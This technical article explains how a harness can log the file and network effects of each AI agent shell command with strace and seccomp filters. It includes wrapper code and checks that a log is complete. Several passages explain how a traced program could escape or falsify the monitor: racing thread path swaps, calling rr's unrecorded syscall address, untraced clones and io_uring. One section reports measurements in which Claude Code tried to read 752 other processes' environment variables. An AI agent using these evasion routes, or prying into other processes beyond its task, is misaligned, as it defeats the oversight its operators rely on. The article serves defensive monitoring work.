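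When the setup checks fail, strace 5.16 writes "seccomp filter is requested but unavailable" to standard error, a warning the manual does not mention. If the user has not limited the trace with `-e trace=`, it instead reports that there are no calls to filter. The command's exit status is the same in either case, so if a harness ignores these messages, slow tracing may be the only sign of the problem.

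A harness can check in advance whether strace can use a seccomp filter by running a trivial command with the same options and looking for strace's warning. The script *filter_seccomp.sh* does this for strace's own tests, and skips those that need a filter if the warning appears. Checking first also keeps the warning out of the output that the model receives, where it could look like an error from the agent's command.

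If the checks pass but strace 5.16 then cannot install the finished filter, it reports an error and does not start the command. This should be rare, since the checks install a similar filter in a test process first.

**Stricter filters hide calls.** A process can have several filters, for example one from a container and one from strace. The kernel runs all of them and follows the strictest result. The Linux manual gives the order, from strictest to most permissive:

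| Result | What the kernel does | Does strace's filter still cause a stop? |
|---|---|---|
| `SECCOMP_RET_KILL_PROCESS`, `SECCOMP_RET_KILL_THREAD` | Ends the process or thread | No |
| `SECCOMP_RET_TRAP` | Sends the thread a signal instead of running the call | No |
| `SECCOMP_RET_ERRNO` | Returns an error instead of running the call | No |
| `SECCOMP_RET_USER_NOTIF` | Passes the call to a supervising process | No |
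| `SECCOMP_RET_TRACE` | Notifies the tracer | Yes |
| `SECCOMP_RET_LOG` | Logs the call and runs it | Yes |
| `SECCOMP_RET_ALLOW` | Runs the call | Yes |

Suppose a sandbox refuses all network connections with the error EPERM, and a package's installation script tries to contact an outside server. On Linux 4.8 or later, plain strace records the attempt:

```
connect(3, {sa_family=AF_INET, sin_port=htons(443), ...}, 16) = -1 EPERM (Operation not permitted)
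```

With `--seccomp-bpf`, the line is missing because the sandbox's refusal takes precedence over strace's request to stop at the call. No data left the machine in either case, but a reviewer would probably want to know that an installation script tried to send some.

The sandbox can have the kernel log refused calls by installing its filter with the flag `SECCOMP_FILTER_FLAG_LOG`, available since Linux 4.14. The kernel then logs every filter result except `SECCOMP_RET_ALLOW`, unless the administrator has turned off logging for that result. The harness has to match these entries to the right command, for example by process ID and time. If the harness can't change the sandbox, it can use plain strace for commands that run unfamiliar code, which is slower.

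The conflict between `--seccomp-bpf` and `sudo`, which comes from the `no_new_privs` setting, is a further limit.

### Testing flags inside the filter

Most files that a build opens are headers and libraries, which it only reads. An effect log limited to changes does not need the `openat` calls for these files, but strace's filters select every `openat` because they test only the call's number and ABI. A developer who writes a separate tracer can install a more selective filter.

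For each call, the kernel gives the filter the call's number, the ABI, the address of the instruction that made the call, and up to six arguments as plain numbers. The third argument of `openat` contains the flags, so a filter can test whether the program asked to write:

```
if call.nr == 257:                                  # openat
    if call.args[2] includes O_WRONLY, O_RDWR, O_CREAT or O_TRUNC:
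        return SECCOMP_RET_TRACE
    return SECCOMP_RET_ALLOW
```

`O_RDWR` requests reading and writing, and `O_TRUNC` empties an existing file. The test should check only the lower 32 bits of the argument. The kernel ignores the upper half for an argument of this type, but the filter receives all 64 bits. If the filter compared the full value with a list of known flags, a program could set extra bits in the upper half and open a file for writing without triggering a stop.

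Testing the flags can save a lot of time. Suppose that 300,000 of the 2,000,000 calls in the earlier example are `openat`, that only 20,000 of those open a file for writing, and that the log also needs 10,000 other calls. Selecting every `openat` adds about 6.3 seconds. Testing the flags reduces the chosen calls from 310,000 to 30,000 and the added time to 0.7 seconds. These numbers are also illustrative.

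In exchange, the log no longer shows what the command read. If a script reads a file of passwords and sends it to a server, the log shows the connection but not that the script read the file.

A filter cannot select calls by path, so it cannot limit the stops to files in the project directory or ignore those in `/usr/include`. The second argument of `openat` is the path's memory address, and a filter cannot read what is stored there. strace's `-P` option limits the log to a chosen path, but strace checks the path only after the program has stopped and strace has fetched the path from memory.

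Some newer system calls, such as `openat2`, also take their flags in a structure in memory. A seccomp filter can't read that structure, so it has to select either all `openat2` calls or none. A filter for an effect log should select all of them, because a program could otherwise use `openat2` to open a file for writing without triggering a stop.

According to *Introducing strace --seccomp-bpf*, path checks would be unsafe for a sandbox even if seccomp filters could read memory. Threads in a process share memory, so another thread could replace a harmless path after the filter approved it but before the kernel used it.

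strace's log has a similar weakness. strace reads the path while one thread is halted, but the program's other threads can keep running and change it before the kernel opens the file. Ordinary programs have no reason to do this. A malicious one could use it to make the log show the wrong file, with or without a filter. The `-y` option helps with calls that open files, because it prints the path of the returned file descriptor, which comes from the kernel.

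### Recording calls inside the program

A filter saves little time on calls that are both common and important to the log. To speed those up, a recorder has to avoid switching to a separate process for every call. rr does this by putting part of the recorder inside the traced program.

rr first loads a small library into the program. When the program reaches a system call instruction for the first time, it makes an ordinary ptrace stop, and rr tries to replace the instruction with a jump into the library. From then on, the library makes the call on the program's behalf, writes the result to a buffer that it shares with rr, and returns to the program. rr collects the contents of the buffer the next time the program stops for another reason.

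The library's own calls must not cause stops, or the library would have no benefit. rr places a special system call instruction at a fixed address and installs a filter that tests the instruction's address instead of the call's number. The filter allows any call from that address and returns `SECCOMP_RET_TRACE` for all others. Calls that the library does not handle, or that rr could not redirect, still go through ptrace, so rr still records them.

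One of rr's benchmarks copied 15,200 files (732 megabytes), which took 1.04 seconds untraced. Recording took 24.5 times as long with a ptrace stop at every call's entry and exit, and 3.7 times as long with the library. Also sharing file data with the recording, instead of copying it, reduced this to 1.5 times. The recording times include work that an effect log does not require, such as saving the data that the program reads.

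The build tool LaForge uses a similar method, and its median overhead of 16% on full builds suggests the method could work for an effect log.

One of the method's two main disadvantages is the amount of engineering it requires. On x86, a system call instruction is two bytes long and its replacement needs five, so rr also has to overwrite the next instruction and reproduce that instruction's effect elsewhere. The library also has to behave correctly when a signal interrupts it and when a program uses an unusual memory layout. O'Callahan and colleagues describe the method as a large maintenance burden, although they could not have met their performance goals without it.

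Some of that work is specific to rr. For example, rr runs only one thread at a time, so it must detect when a call inside the library is waiting. A logger that lets all threads run would not need to do this.

The other disadvantage is that the recorder now runs partly inside the program it records. O'Callahan and colleagues state that the library cannot be protected from malicious programs. A program could overwrite the shared buffer, or jump directly to the special instruction and make calls that neither the library nor ptrace records. Any recorder with this design has some version of the problem. It matters little when an agent runs a compiler, but the agent may also install a package that someone has tampered with. strace writes its log from a separate process, and the traced program cannot skip a stop by changing its own memory.

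Short-lived programs also benefit less, because they may make most of their system calls before the library is ready.

### User notification

Since Linux 5.0, a filter can also return `SECCOMP_RET_USER_NOTIF`, which sends the call to a supervising process without using ptrace. A process that installs such a filter with the flag `SECCOMP_FILTER_FLAG_NEW_LISTENER` gets a file descriptor for the notifications, which it can pass to the supervisor. For each chosen call, the kernel pauses the thread and notifies the supervisor. The supervisor can then supply an error or a result or, since Linux 5.5, let the kernel carry out the call.

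A chosen call needs about two context switches, one to the supervisor and one back, instead of four with strace. If the switches account for most of c, the overhead per chosen call falls by nearly half. The overhead for each of the other calls is still e.

User notification also leaves the ptrace connection free, so an agent could run gdb or a test built with LeakSanitizer while the supervisor logged its calls, which is impossible under `strace -f`. The notifications arrive through a file descriptor, so several threads can handle them, whereas all ptrace requests for a process have to come from the thread that attached to it.

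The saving comes from leaving out the second stop, so the supervisor does not receive the result when the kernel carries out the call. The log would show that a program tried to delete `app.conf`, but not whether it succeeded. To find out, the supervisor could compare the disk before and after the call, or carry out the call itself and return the result to the program. For the second option, the supervisor must reproduce the program's permissions, working directory and open files, and a mistake would change what the command does.

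A ptrace tracer can also skip the exit stop, and give up the call's result, by restarting the thread with `PTRACE_CONT` after the seccomp-stop. It can choose this for each call separately, so it can wait for the results of deletions and renames but not of `connect`. strace always waits for the result of a chosen call.

User notification also provides less information about processes. ptrace reports every new process, exec and exit, and strace uses these reports to follow the process tree. A supervisor is notified only when a chosen call starts. The notification for `clone` arrives before the child exists, so it cannot contain the child's process ID. The supervisor has to find each process's parent another way, for example by reading `/proc`. If the original parent has exited, `/proc` may already show a different one.

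User notification shares some of the limits of `--seccomp-bpf`. An unprivileged process still needs `no_new_privs`, so `sudo` does not work. If the supervisor exits and its file descriptor closes, the chosen calls fail with ENOSYS. A thread can also have only one filter that sends notifications, so the method may be unavailable in a container whose manager already uses one. In that container, `strace --seccomp-bpf` would also miss the calls selected by the manager's filter, because user notification takes precedence over a ptrace stop.

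## Setting up strace to log one agent command at a time

A harness can keep one log per tool call by starting strace where it would otherwise start bash. This Python function is a minimal wrapper:

```python
def run_logged(call_id, command, workspace, limit):
    log_dir = LOG_ROOT / call_id             # outside the workspace
    log_dir.mkdir(mode=0o700)                # fails if the ID is already in use
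    argv = ["strace", "-f", "--seccomp-bpf", "-y", "-ttt", "-s", "256",
            "-e", "trace=" + CALLS, "-o", str(log_dir / "trace.log"),
            "--", "bash", "-c", command]
    proc = subprocess.Popen(argv, cwd=workspace, stdin=DEVNULL,
                            stdout=PIPE, stderr=PIPE, start_new_session=True)
    try:
        out, err = proc.communicate(timeout=limit)
    except subprocess.TimeoutExpired:
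        os.killpg(proc.pid, signal.SIGTERM)  # ends the command, not strace
        try:
            out, err = proc.communicate(timeout=5)
        except subprocess.TimeoutExpired:
            proc.kill()                      # ends strace and everything it traces
            out, err = proc.communicate()
    return proc.returncode, out, err
```

The directory name is the ID of the model's tool call, so a reviewer can find the trace for a given request. In the same directory, the harness should also save the full command text, the working directory, the start and end times, the exit status and the strace options.

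The timeout has two steps so that the log includes the end of the command. The harness first sends SIGTERM to the whole process group, which normally ends the shell and its children but not strace. If any processes are still running after five seconds, the harness kills strace, and `--seccomp-bpf` makes the kernel kill the remaining processes.

This version waits for background processes, so an agent that starts servers needs the `-D` option as well.

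### The options

| Option | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `-f` | Traces every process and thread that the command starts |
| `--seccomp-bpf` | Stops the command only at the selected calls |
| `-y` | Prints the path next to each file descriptor, and the working directory next to `AT_FDCWD` |
| `-ttt` | Prints the time at which each call began, in seconds since 1970 with microseconds |
| `-s 256` | Prints up to 256 bytes of each string, such as an argument to a program |
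| `-e trace=` | Selects the system calls |
| `-o` | Writes the trace to a file instead of standard error |

The 32-byte default for `-s` would cut off many compiler and `curl` arguments. A much higher limit makes the log larger and more likely to contain passwords.

The log should be outside the agent's workspace. Inside the workspace, `git add -A` could commit it, `rm -rf` could delete it, and a recursive `grep` would search it while strace is still writing to it. A separate directory doesn't protect the log from a malicious command running as the same user. To prevent tampering, strace has to run as another user, for example as root with `-u`, and write to a directory that the agent's user cannot change.

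The `-ff` option gives each process its own file, which avoids split lines and helps a person follow one compiler. For a program that extracts effects, a single file is usually better because it is already in order. With `-ff`, a configure script that starts 5,000 processes would also leave 5,000 files. The command `strace-log-merge trace.log > merged.log` combines separate files.

### Choosing the system calls

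According to *strace(1)*, `-e trace=` accepts regular expressions, which helps because many calls have several variants. The following list selects calls by purpose:

```python
CALLS = ",".join([
    "/^(open|creat|mknod)",                         # open or create a file
    "/^(mkdir|rmdir|rename|link|symlink|unlink)",   # add, move or remove names
    "/truncate",                                    # change a file's size
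    "/(chmod|chown|utime)",                         # permissions, owner, times
    "/(set|remove)xattr",                           # extra attributes
    "/chdir",                                       # working directory
    "%process",                                     # start, exec and exit
    "io_uring_setup",                               # sign of hidden operations
    "connect", "bind",                              # optional: network
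])
```

The expression `/^(mkdir|rmdir|rename|link|symlink|unlink)` also matches `renameat2` and `unlinkat`, and `/(chmod|chown|utime)` matches `chown32`, which 32-bit programs use. The list also works on 64-bit ARM, which has newer variants in place of `open` and `rename`. If a harness lists individual names instead, strace reports an error for any call the machine lacks, unless the name starts with a question mark, as in `?rename`.

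The list includes directory changes so that readers of the log can resolve relative paths. With `-y`, strace prints the working directory for calls such as `openat` that take a directory argument. Older calls have no such argument, so `unlink("app.conf")` is ambiguous unless the log also contains the process's last `chdir`. If commands run as root, the list should include `chroot` and `mount`, which can change what a path refers to.

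A shorter alternative, `-e trace=%file`, selects every call that takes a file name, but it is a poor fit for an effect log. It stops the program at every `stat`, and Python and most build tools make many of these calls. If a test run makes 40,000 at 15 microseconds each, they add 0.6 seconds and 40,000 log lines that record no changes. `%file` also omits calls that change a file through its descriptor, such as `fchmod` and `ftruncate`. It is the better choice for finding out which files a program looked for.

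The list leaves out `read` and `write` because a process normally needs a descriptor opened for writing before it can change a file's contents, and the `openat` line records that. This also applies to changes made with `copy_file_range` or through a shared memory mapping. The log therefore shows which files may have changed, but not whether the program wrote anything, how much, or what. It also misses writes to files that the harness opened before it started strace. For network connections, it shows the address but not the amount of data sent.

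grith, which makes a security proxy for coding agents, reached the same compromise. According to grith's *Syscall interception*, its supervisor stops agents at 87 kinds of system call, but not at `read`, `write` or `writev`, because stopping at those would make supervision unusable. The supervisor therefore judges which files and servers a program touches, not the data it transfers. grith's set includes some calls that the list above omits, such as directory listings and file-backed `mmap`. Its filter lets other `mmap` calls through, whereas strace would have to stop at all of them.

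### Reading the effects of a pytest run

pytest is a common test runner for Python. Suppose an agent's harness starts bash in `/work`, and the agent runs:

```
cd api && python -m pytest -q > report.txt
```

The directory `api` contains `calc.py` and `test_calc.py`, and all the tests pass. This constructed trace omits timestamps, read-only opens and most start-up calls. It also shortens some arguments and the paths that `-y` adds:

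```
4200  execve("/usr/bin/bash", ["bash", "-c", "cd api && python -m pytest -q > "...], ...) = 0
4200  chdir("/work/api") = 0
4200  clone(..., flags=...|SIGCHLD, ...) = 4201
4201  openat(AT_FDCWD</work/api>, "report.txt", O_WRONLY|O_CREAT|O_TRUNC, 0666) = 3
4201  execve("/usr/bin/python", ["python", "-m", "pytest", "-q"], ...) = 0
4201  openat(..., "/tmp/3p6mu1x_", O_RDWR|O_CREAT|O_EXCL|..., 0600) = 4
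4201  unlink("/tmp/3p6mu1x_") = 0
4201  openat(..., "/tmp", O_RDWR|O_EXCL|O_TMPFILE|..., 0600) = 4
4201  mkdir("/work/api/__pycache__", 0777) = 0
4201  openat(..., "/work/api/__pycache__/test_calc.pyc.4201", O_WRONLY|O_CREAT|O_TRUNC, 0666) = 7
4201  rename("/work/api/__pycache__/test_calc.pyc.4201", "/work/api/__pycache__/test_calc.pyc") = 0
4201  openat(..., "/work/api/__pycache__/calc.pyc.1399", O_WRONLY|O_CREAT|O_EXCL, 0644) = 7
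4201  rename("/work/api/__pycache__/calc.pyc.1399", "/work/api/__pycache__/calc.pyc") = 0
4201  mkdir("/work/api/pytest-cache-files-x1k9", 0700) = 0
4201  chmod("/work/api/pytest-cache-files-x1k9", 0755) = 0
4201  openat(..., "/work/api/pytest-cache-files-x1k9/README.md", O_WRONLY|O_CREAT|O_EXCL, 0666) = 7
4201  openat(..., "/work/api/pytest-cache-files-x1k9/.gitignore", O_WRONLY|O_CREAT|O_EXCL, 0666) = 7
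4201  rename("/work/api/pytest-cache-files-x1k9", "/work/api/.pytest_cache") = 0
4201  mkdir("/work/api/pytest-cache-files-x1k9", 0777) = 0
4201  rmdir("/work/api/pytest-cache-files-x1k9") = 0
4201  mkdir("/work/api/.pytest_cache/v/cache", 0777) = -1 ENOENT (No such file or directory)
4201  mkdir("/work/api/.pytest_cache/v", 0777) = 0
4201  mkdir("/work/api/.pytest_cache/v/cache", 0777) = 0
4201  openat(..., "/work/api/.pytest_cache/v/cache/nodeids", O_WRONLY|O_CREAT|O_TRUNC, 0666) = 7
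4201  exit_group(0) = ?
4201  +++ exited with 0 +++
4200  exit_group(0) = ?
4200  +++ exited with 0 +++
```

A program can extract the effects by reading the calls in order and keeping a list of changed paths. A successful open for writing, `mkdir` or `chmod` adds a path, and a deletion marks the path as gone. A rename moves the record to the new name and, if the source is a directory, also moves the records of everything inside it. Without this last step, the list would place `README.md` in `pytest-cache-files-x1k9`, a directory that no longer exists.

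| Path in `/work/api` | Effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| `report.txt` | Created, or emptied if it existed | The shell opened it with `O_CREAT` and `O_TRUNC` |
| `__pycache__/` | Created | `mkdir` succeeded |
| `__pycache__/test_calc.pyc` and `calc.pyc` | Created | Python renamed new files into a new directory |
| `.pytest_cache/` | Created | pytest renamed a new directory to this name |
| `.pytest_cache/README.md` and `.gitignore` | Created | They moved with their directory |
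| `.pytest_cache/v/cache/nodeids` | Created | Its directory was new |

The first row is less certain than the others, because a successful open with `O_CREAT` looks the same in the log whether or not the file already existed. If the call had also used `O_EXCL`, success would mean that the file was new. To determine whether the command overwrote an earlier `report.txt`, the harness needs a list of the files that existed before the command ran.

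Neither of the two files in `/tmp` remained after the command finished. Python created the first to check that the directory was writable, then deleted it. pytest used the second, opened with `O_TMPFILE`, to capture the tests' output. That flag creates a file without a name, so a logger should not report a change to `/tmp` itself.

### Permission to trace

On most computers, an ordinary user can run strace on their own commands. The Yama setting `ptrace_scope`, in `/proc/sys/kernel/yama/ptrace_scope`, determines what is possible:

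| Value | strace starts the command | An ordinary user attaches with `-p` |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Works | Works for the user's own processes |
| 1 | Works | Normally fails, except for the user's own descendants |
| 2 | Needs the capability `CAP_SYS_PTRACE` | Fails |
| 3 | Fails, even for root | Fails, even for root |

`CAP_SYS_PTRACE` is the part of root's power that covers tracing other processes. Attaching to arbitrary processes requires either this capability or a `ptrace_scope` value of 0, according to *strace backend* in the documentation for stracectl, a tool that runs strace and reads its output. grith's supervisor works with Ubuntu's default of 1 because it starts the agent itself.

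The `-D` option needs a separate test because it makes strace attach to a process that is not its descendant. When `ptrace_scope` is 1, Yama allows this only if the command's process has given permission or strace has `CAP_SYS_PTRACE`.

Docker's default seccomp profile allows `ptrace` only on kernel 4.8 and later, because on older kernels a tracer could use it to bypass the filter. If a seccomp profile or Yama still blocks tracing, `docker run --cap-add=SYS_PTRACE` may help, although it also lets processes in the container trace each other more freely.

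Support for ptrace varies across hosted environments. agentsh is a security layer for agents' shell commands, and its *Setup & Integration* documentation lists ptrace as available on AWS Fargate if the task definition includes `SYS_PTRACE`. It lists ptrace as supported on E2B and Daytona, two services that host sandboxes for agents, but not on Modal. For unprivileged Docker containers, Kubernetes pods and gVisor, the entry is "Maybe".

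gVisor is difficult because it runs programs on its own kernel, which handles their system calls in place of the host's. gVisor's *Releasing Systrap* (2023) explains that this kernel itself uses ptrace to set up the program's threads and puts a very restrictive seccomp filter on them. strace inside the sandbox therefore depends on how well gVisor imitates ptrace, and strace on the host would mostly record gVisor's own requests. gVisor's runtime has a `--strace` option that logs the sandboxed program's calls, which may be the better source.

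The right arrangement can differ even between one company's products. According to Anthropic's overview of its sandboxes, quoted in *30th May 2026* (Willison, 2026), Claude.ai uses gVisor, while Claude Code on Linux uses Bubblewrap, which restricts what a process can see without replacing the kernel. With Bubblewrap, the harness can start strace outside the sandbox and have strace run the sandbox command. This order matters if the sandbox forbids ptrace, as another agent sandbox, Greywall, does with its seccomp filter, according to an article on DEV Community.

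The harness can check all this at start-up by running the wrapper on a command with known effects, such as creating, renaming and deleting a file in the workspace, then looking for the matching system calls in the log.

### Checking that a log is complete

A log with missing lines looks like the log of a command that did less. After each command, the harness should check the following:

| Check | Possible cause if it fails |
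|---|---|
| The log begins with a successful `execve` of bash | strace could not trace, so the command never ran |
| Every process has an "exited" or "killed by" line | strace was killed, the disk filled up, or the process is still running |
| Standard error has no messages from strace | The filter was unavailable, or strace could not write the log |
| No `clone` line has the flag `CLONE_UNTRACED` | The command started a process that strace did not follow |
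| There is no `io_uring_setup` line or connection to a service such as Docker | Some changes may have happened out of strace's view |
| The log's disk still has free space | The end of the log may be missing |

The first check also keeps a false result from reaching the model. If strace fails to start the command, it exits with an error status, which the harness could report as a failure of the command.

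For the second check, the harness collects the process IDs at the start of the lines and the IDs that `clone`, `fork` and `vfork` returned. Threads need an exit line too, except a thread named in a "superseded" line, because that thread continued under the process's own ID. The harness should not use `-e signal=none` to shorten the log, because that setting can also remove the "killed by" lines.

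A missing filter only slows the trace. However, none of these checks will detect calls that a sandbox's own filter blocked, because a filtered trace omits them.

A log's size depends mainly on how many files the command opens. At 150 bytes per line, a build with 300,000 `openat` calls produces a log of about 45 megabytes. Logs should have their own partition or quota so that a build can fill the workspace's disk without truncating its log.

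The result of the checks belongs next to the log. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an agent recorder that does this, although it captures model and tool calls rather than tracing with ptrace. When the recorder drops events or part of it fails, it notes this in `capture-health.json`. It also treats its log directory as untrusted once the agent's program has exited, because that program can write there. In earlier versions, a program could put a symbolic link in the directory and cause the recorder to rewrite a file somewhere else. The recorder now removes such links without following them and marks the record as tampered with.

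### Secrets in the log

A trace can contain passwords that appear nowhere else in the agent's records. Suppose an agent runs `./deploy.sh`, and the script reads an access token from a file and passes it to `curl`:

```
execve("/usr/bin/curl", ["curl", "-H", "Authorization: Bearer 9f2c..."], ...) = 0
```

The token appears in the `execve` line but not in the command text or the output. By default, strace prints only the number of environment variables for each `execve` call. With `-v`, it prints their values, which often include keys for cloud services, so the harness should not use that option. Leaving `read` and `write` out of the trace also keeps the contents of files such as `.env` out of the log.

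strace can send its output to another program instead of a file. If the argument of `-o` begins with `|`, strace runs the rest as a command and pipes the trace to it. The harness can use this to replace known secrets before they reach the disk, but not together with `-ff`.

Automatic removal will miss some secrets. NovaFabric scans its records with a set of patterns, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili lists secrets that these patterns miss, including passwords, database connection strings, bearer tokens and several kinds of cloud key. The harness should therefore restrict who can read the logs, delete them after a fixed period, and avoid passing a raw trace to the model.

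### Agent tools that use strace or ptrace

In March 2026, grith ran two coding agents under `strace -f` on the same task and compared their behavior in *Claude Code Attempted 752 /proc/\*/environ Reads. 256 Succeeded. Codex*. Each agent had to add input checks to one function in a Node.js project, an edit of about 20 lines. The traces covered `open`, `openat`, `connect`, `execve` and `getdents64`, which lists directories.

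| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 17.9 s | 42.2 s |
| Different files read | 2,779 | 303 |
| Files written | 10 | 20 |
| Directory scans | 368 | 750 |
| Different subprocesses | 14 | 25 |

Claude Code mostly read its own plugins and settings. It also tried to read the environment variables of 752 running processes, apparently to find those of the shell that had started it, and succeeded for 256. Both agents opened `~/.npmrc`, which can hold an access token for the npm package registry, because they ran npm and npm always reads that file.

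These traces covered whole sessions, so they mix the agent's own background activity with the effects of its commands. Logging each command separately leaves out most of that background activity. grith's list of system calls also lacks `rename`, `unlink` and `mkdir`, so its counts of written files omit deletions and would record an edit by `sed -i` under the temporary file's name. grith sells a product that addresses the problem it describes, but it published the project and its analysis scripts so that others can repeat the test.

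That product combines a seccomp filter with ptrace and decides on each selected call before the kernel carries it out. An effect log also needs the call's result, but the product resumes approved calls with `PTRACE_CONT` and does not stop again to read it. grith's *performance tuning* puts the typical overhead at under 50 microseconds per intercepted call, including 1 to 5 to wake the supervisor and 15 to 40 to classify the call. The page's estimate for the filter is 0.5 microseconds per call, ten times the value in the earlier worked example. At that rate, the example's 1.9 million unselected calls would add about one second instead of 0.1. For whole sessions, grith's *Supervising AI agents with seccomp-BPF and ptrace* gives only a target of less than 5% slowdown. In *Agent-Warden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured 0.2 to 3.5% for a recorder based on eBPF.

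In another test, grith used its supervisor to log every process that the two agents started when asked to reply with the word "ok". grith's *Codex Asks What Linux It Is Running On 96 Times* found that Codex ran `lsb_release -a`, which prints the name of the Linux distribution, about 96 times per session.

agentsh treats ptrace as a fallback. It normally uses other kernel features to check an agent's commands, and its ptrace mode is for places where those are unavailable, such as Fargate. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, agree that ptrace is the only way to record system calls in some restricted containers, though they rate it poorly for speed. They also warn that a malicious process can ask another process to trace it, which keeps a monitor from attaching. The wrapper avoids this because strace attaches before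 the command starts.

Other tools use strace to find out what a command needs. GreyhavenHQ's *Greywall* has a learning mode that runs an agent under strace, records the files it accesses and generates a sandbox configuration from them. The next run loads that configuration automatically, so it could permit anything harmful the agent did during the learning run. *src/exec/sandbox-runtime.ts*, from the documentation of the task runner vx, describes a plan to use strace to detect attempts to read forbidden files. On Linux, vx's sandbox hides these files, and a program that ignores the resulting "No such file" error leaves no sign that it tried to read one, but a trace would show the failed `openat`.

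Researchers have also used system calls to check machine learning models for malicious code, which can run when someone loads a model. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) translate system calls into actions such as starting a process, then flag any action that loading or running a model should not need. They tested 77,974 public models as well as known attacks and observed no false alarms or missed attacks. They attribute this to the small range of actions that models normally perform on a computer. An agent's shell commands are far more varied, so a fixed list of expected actions would probably raise many more false alarms.
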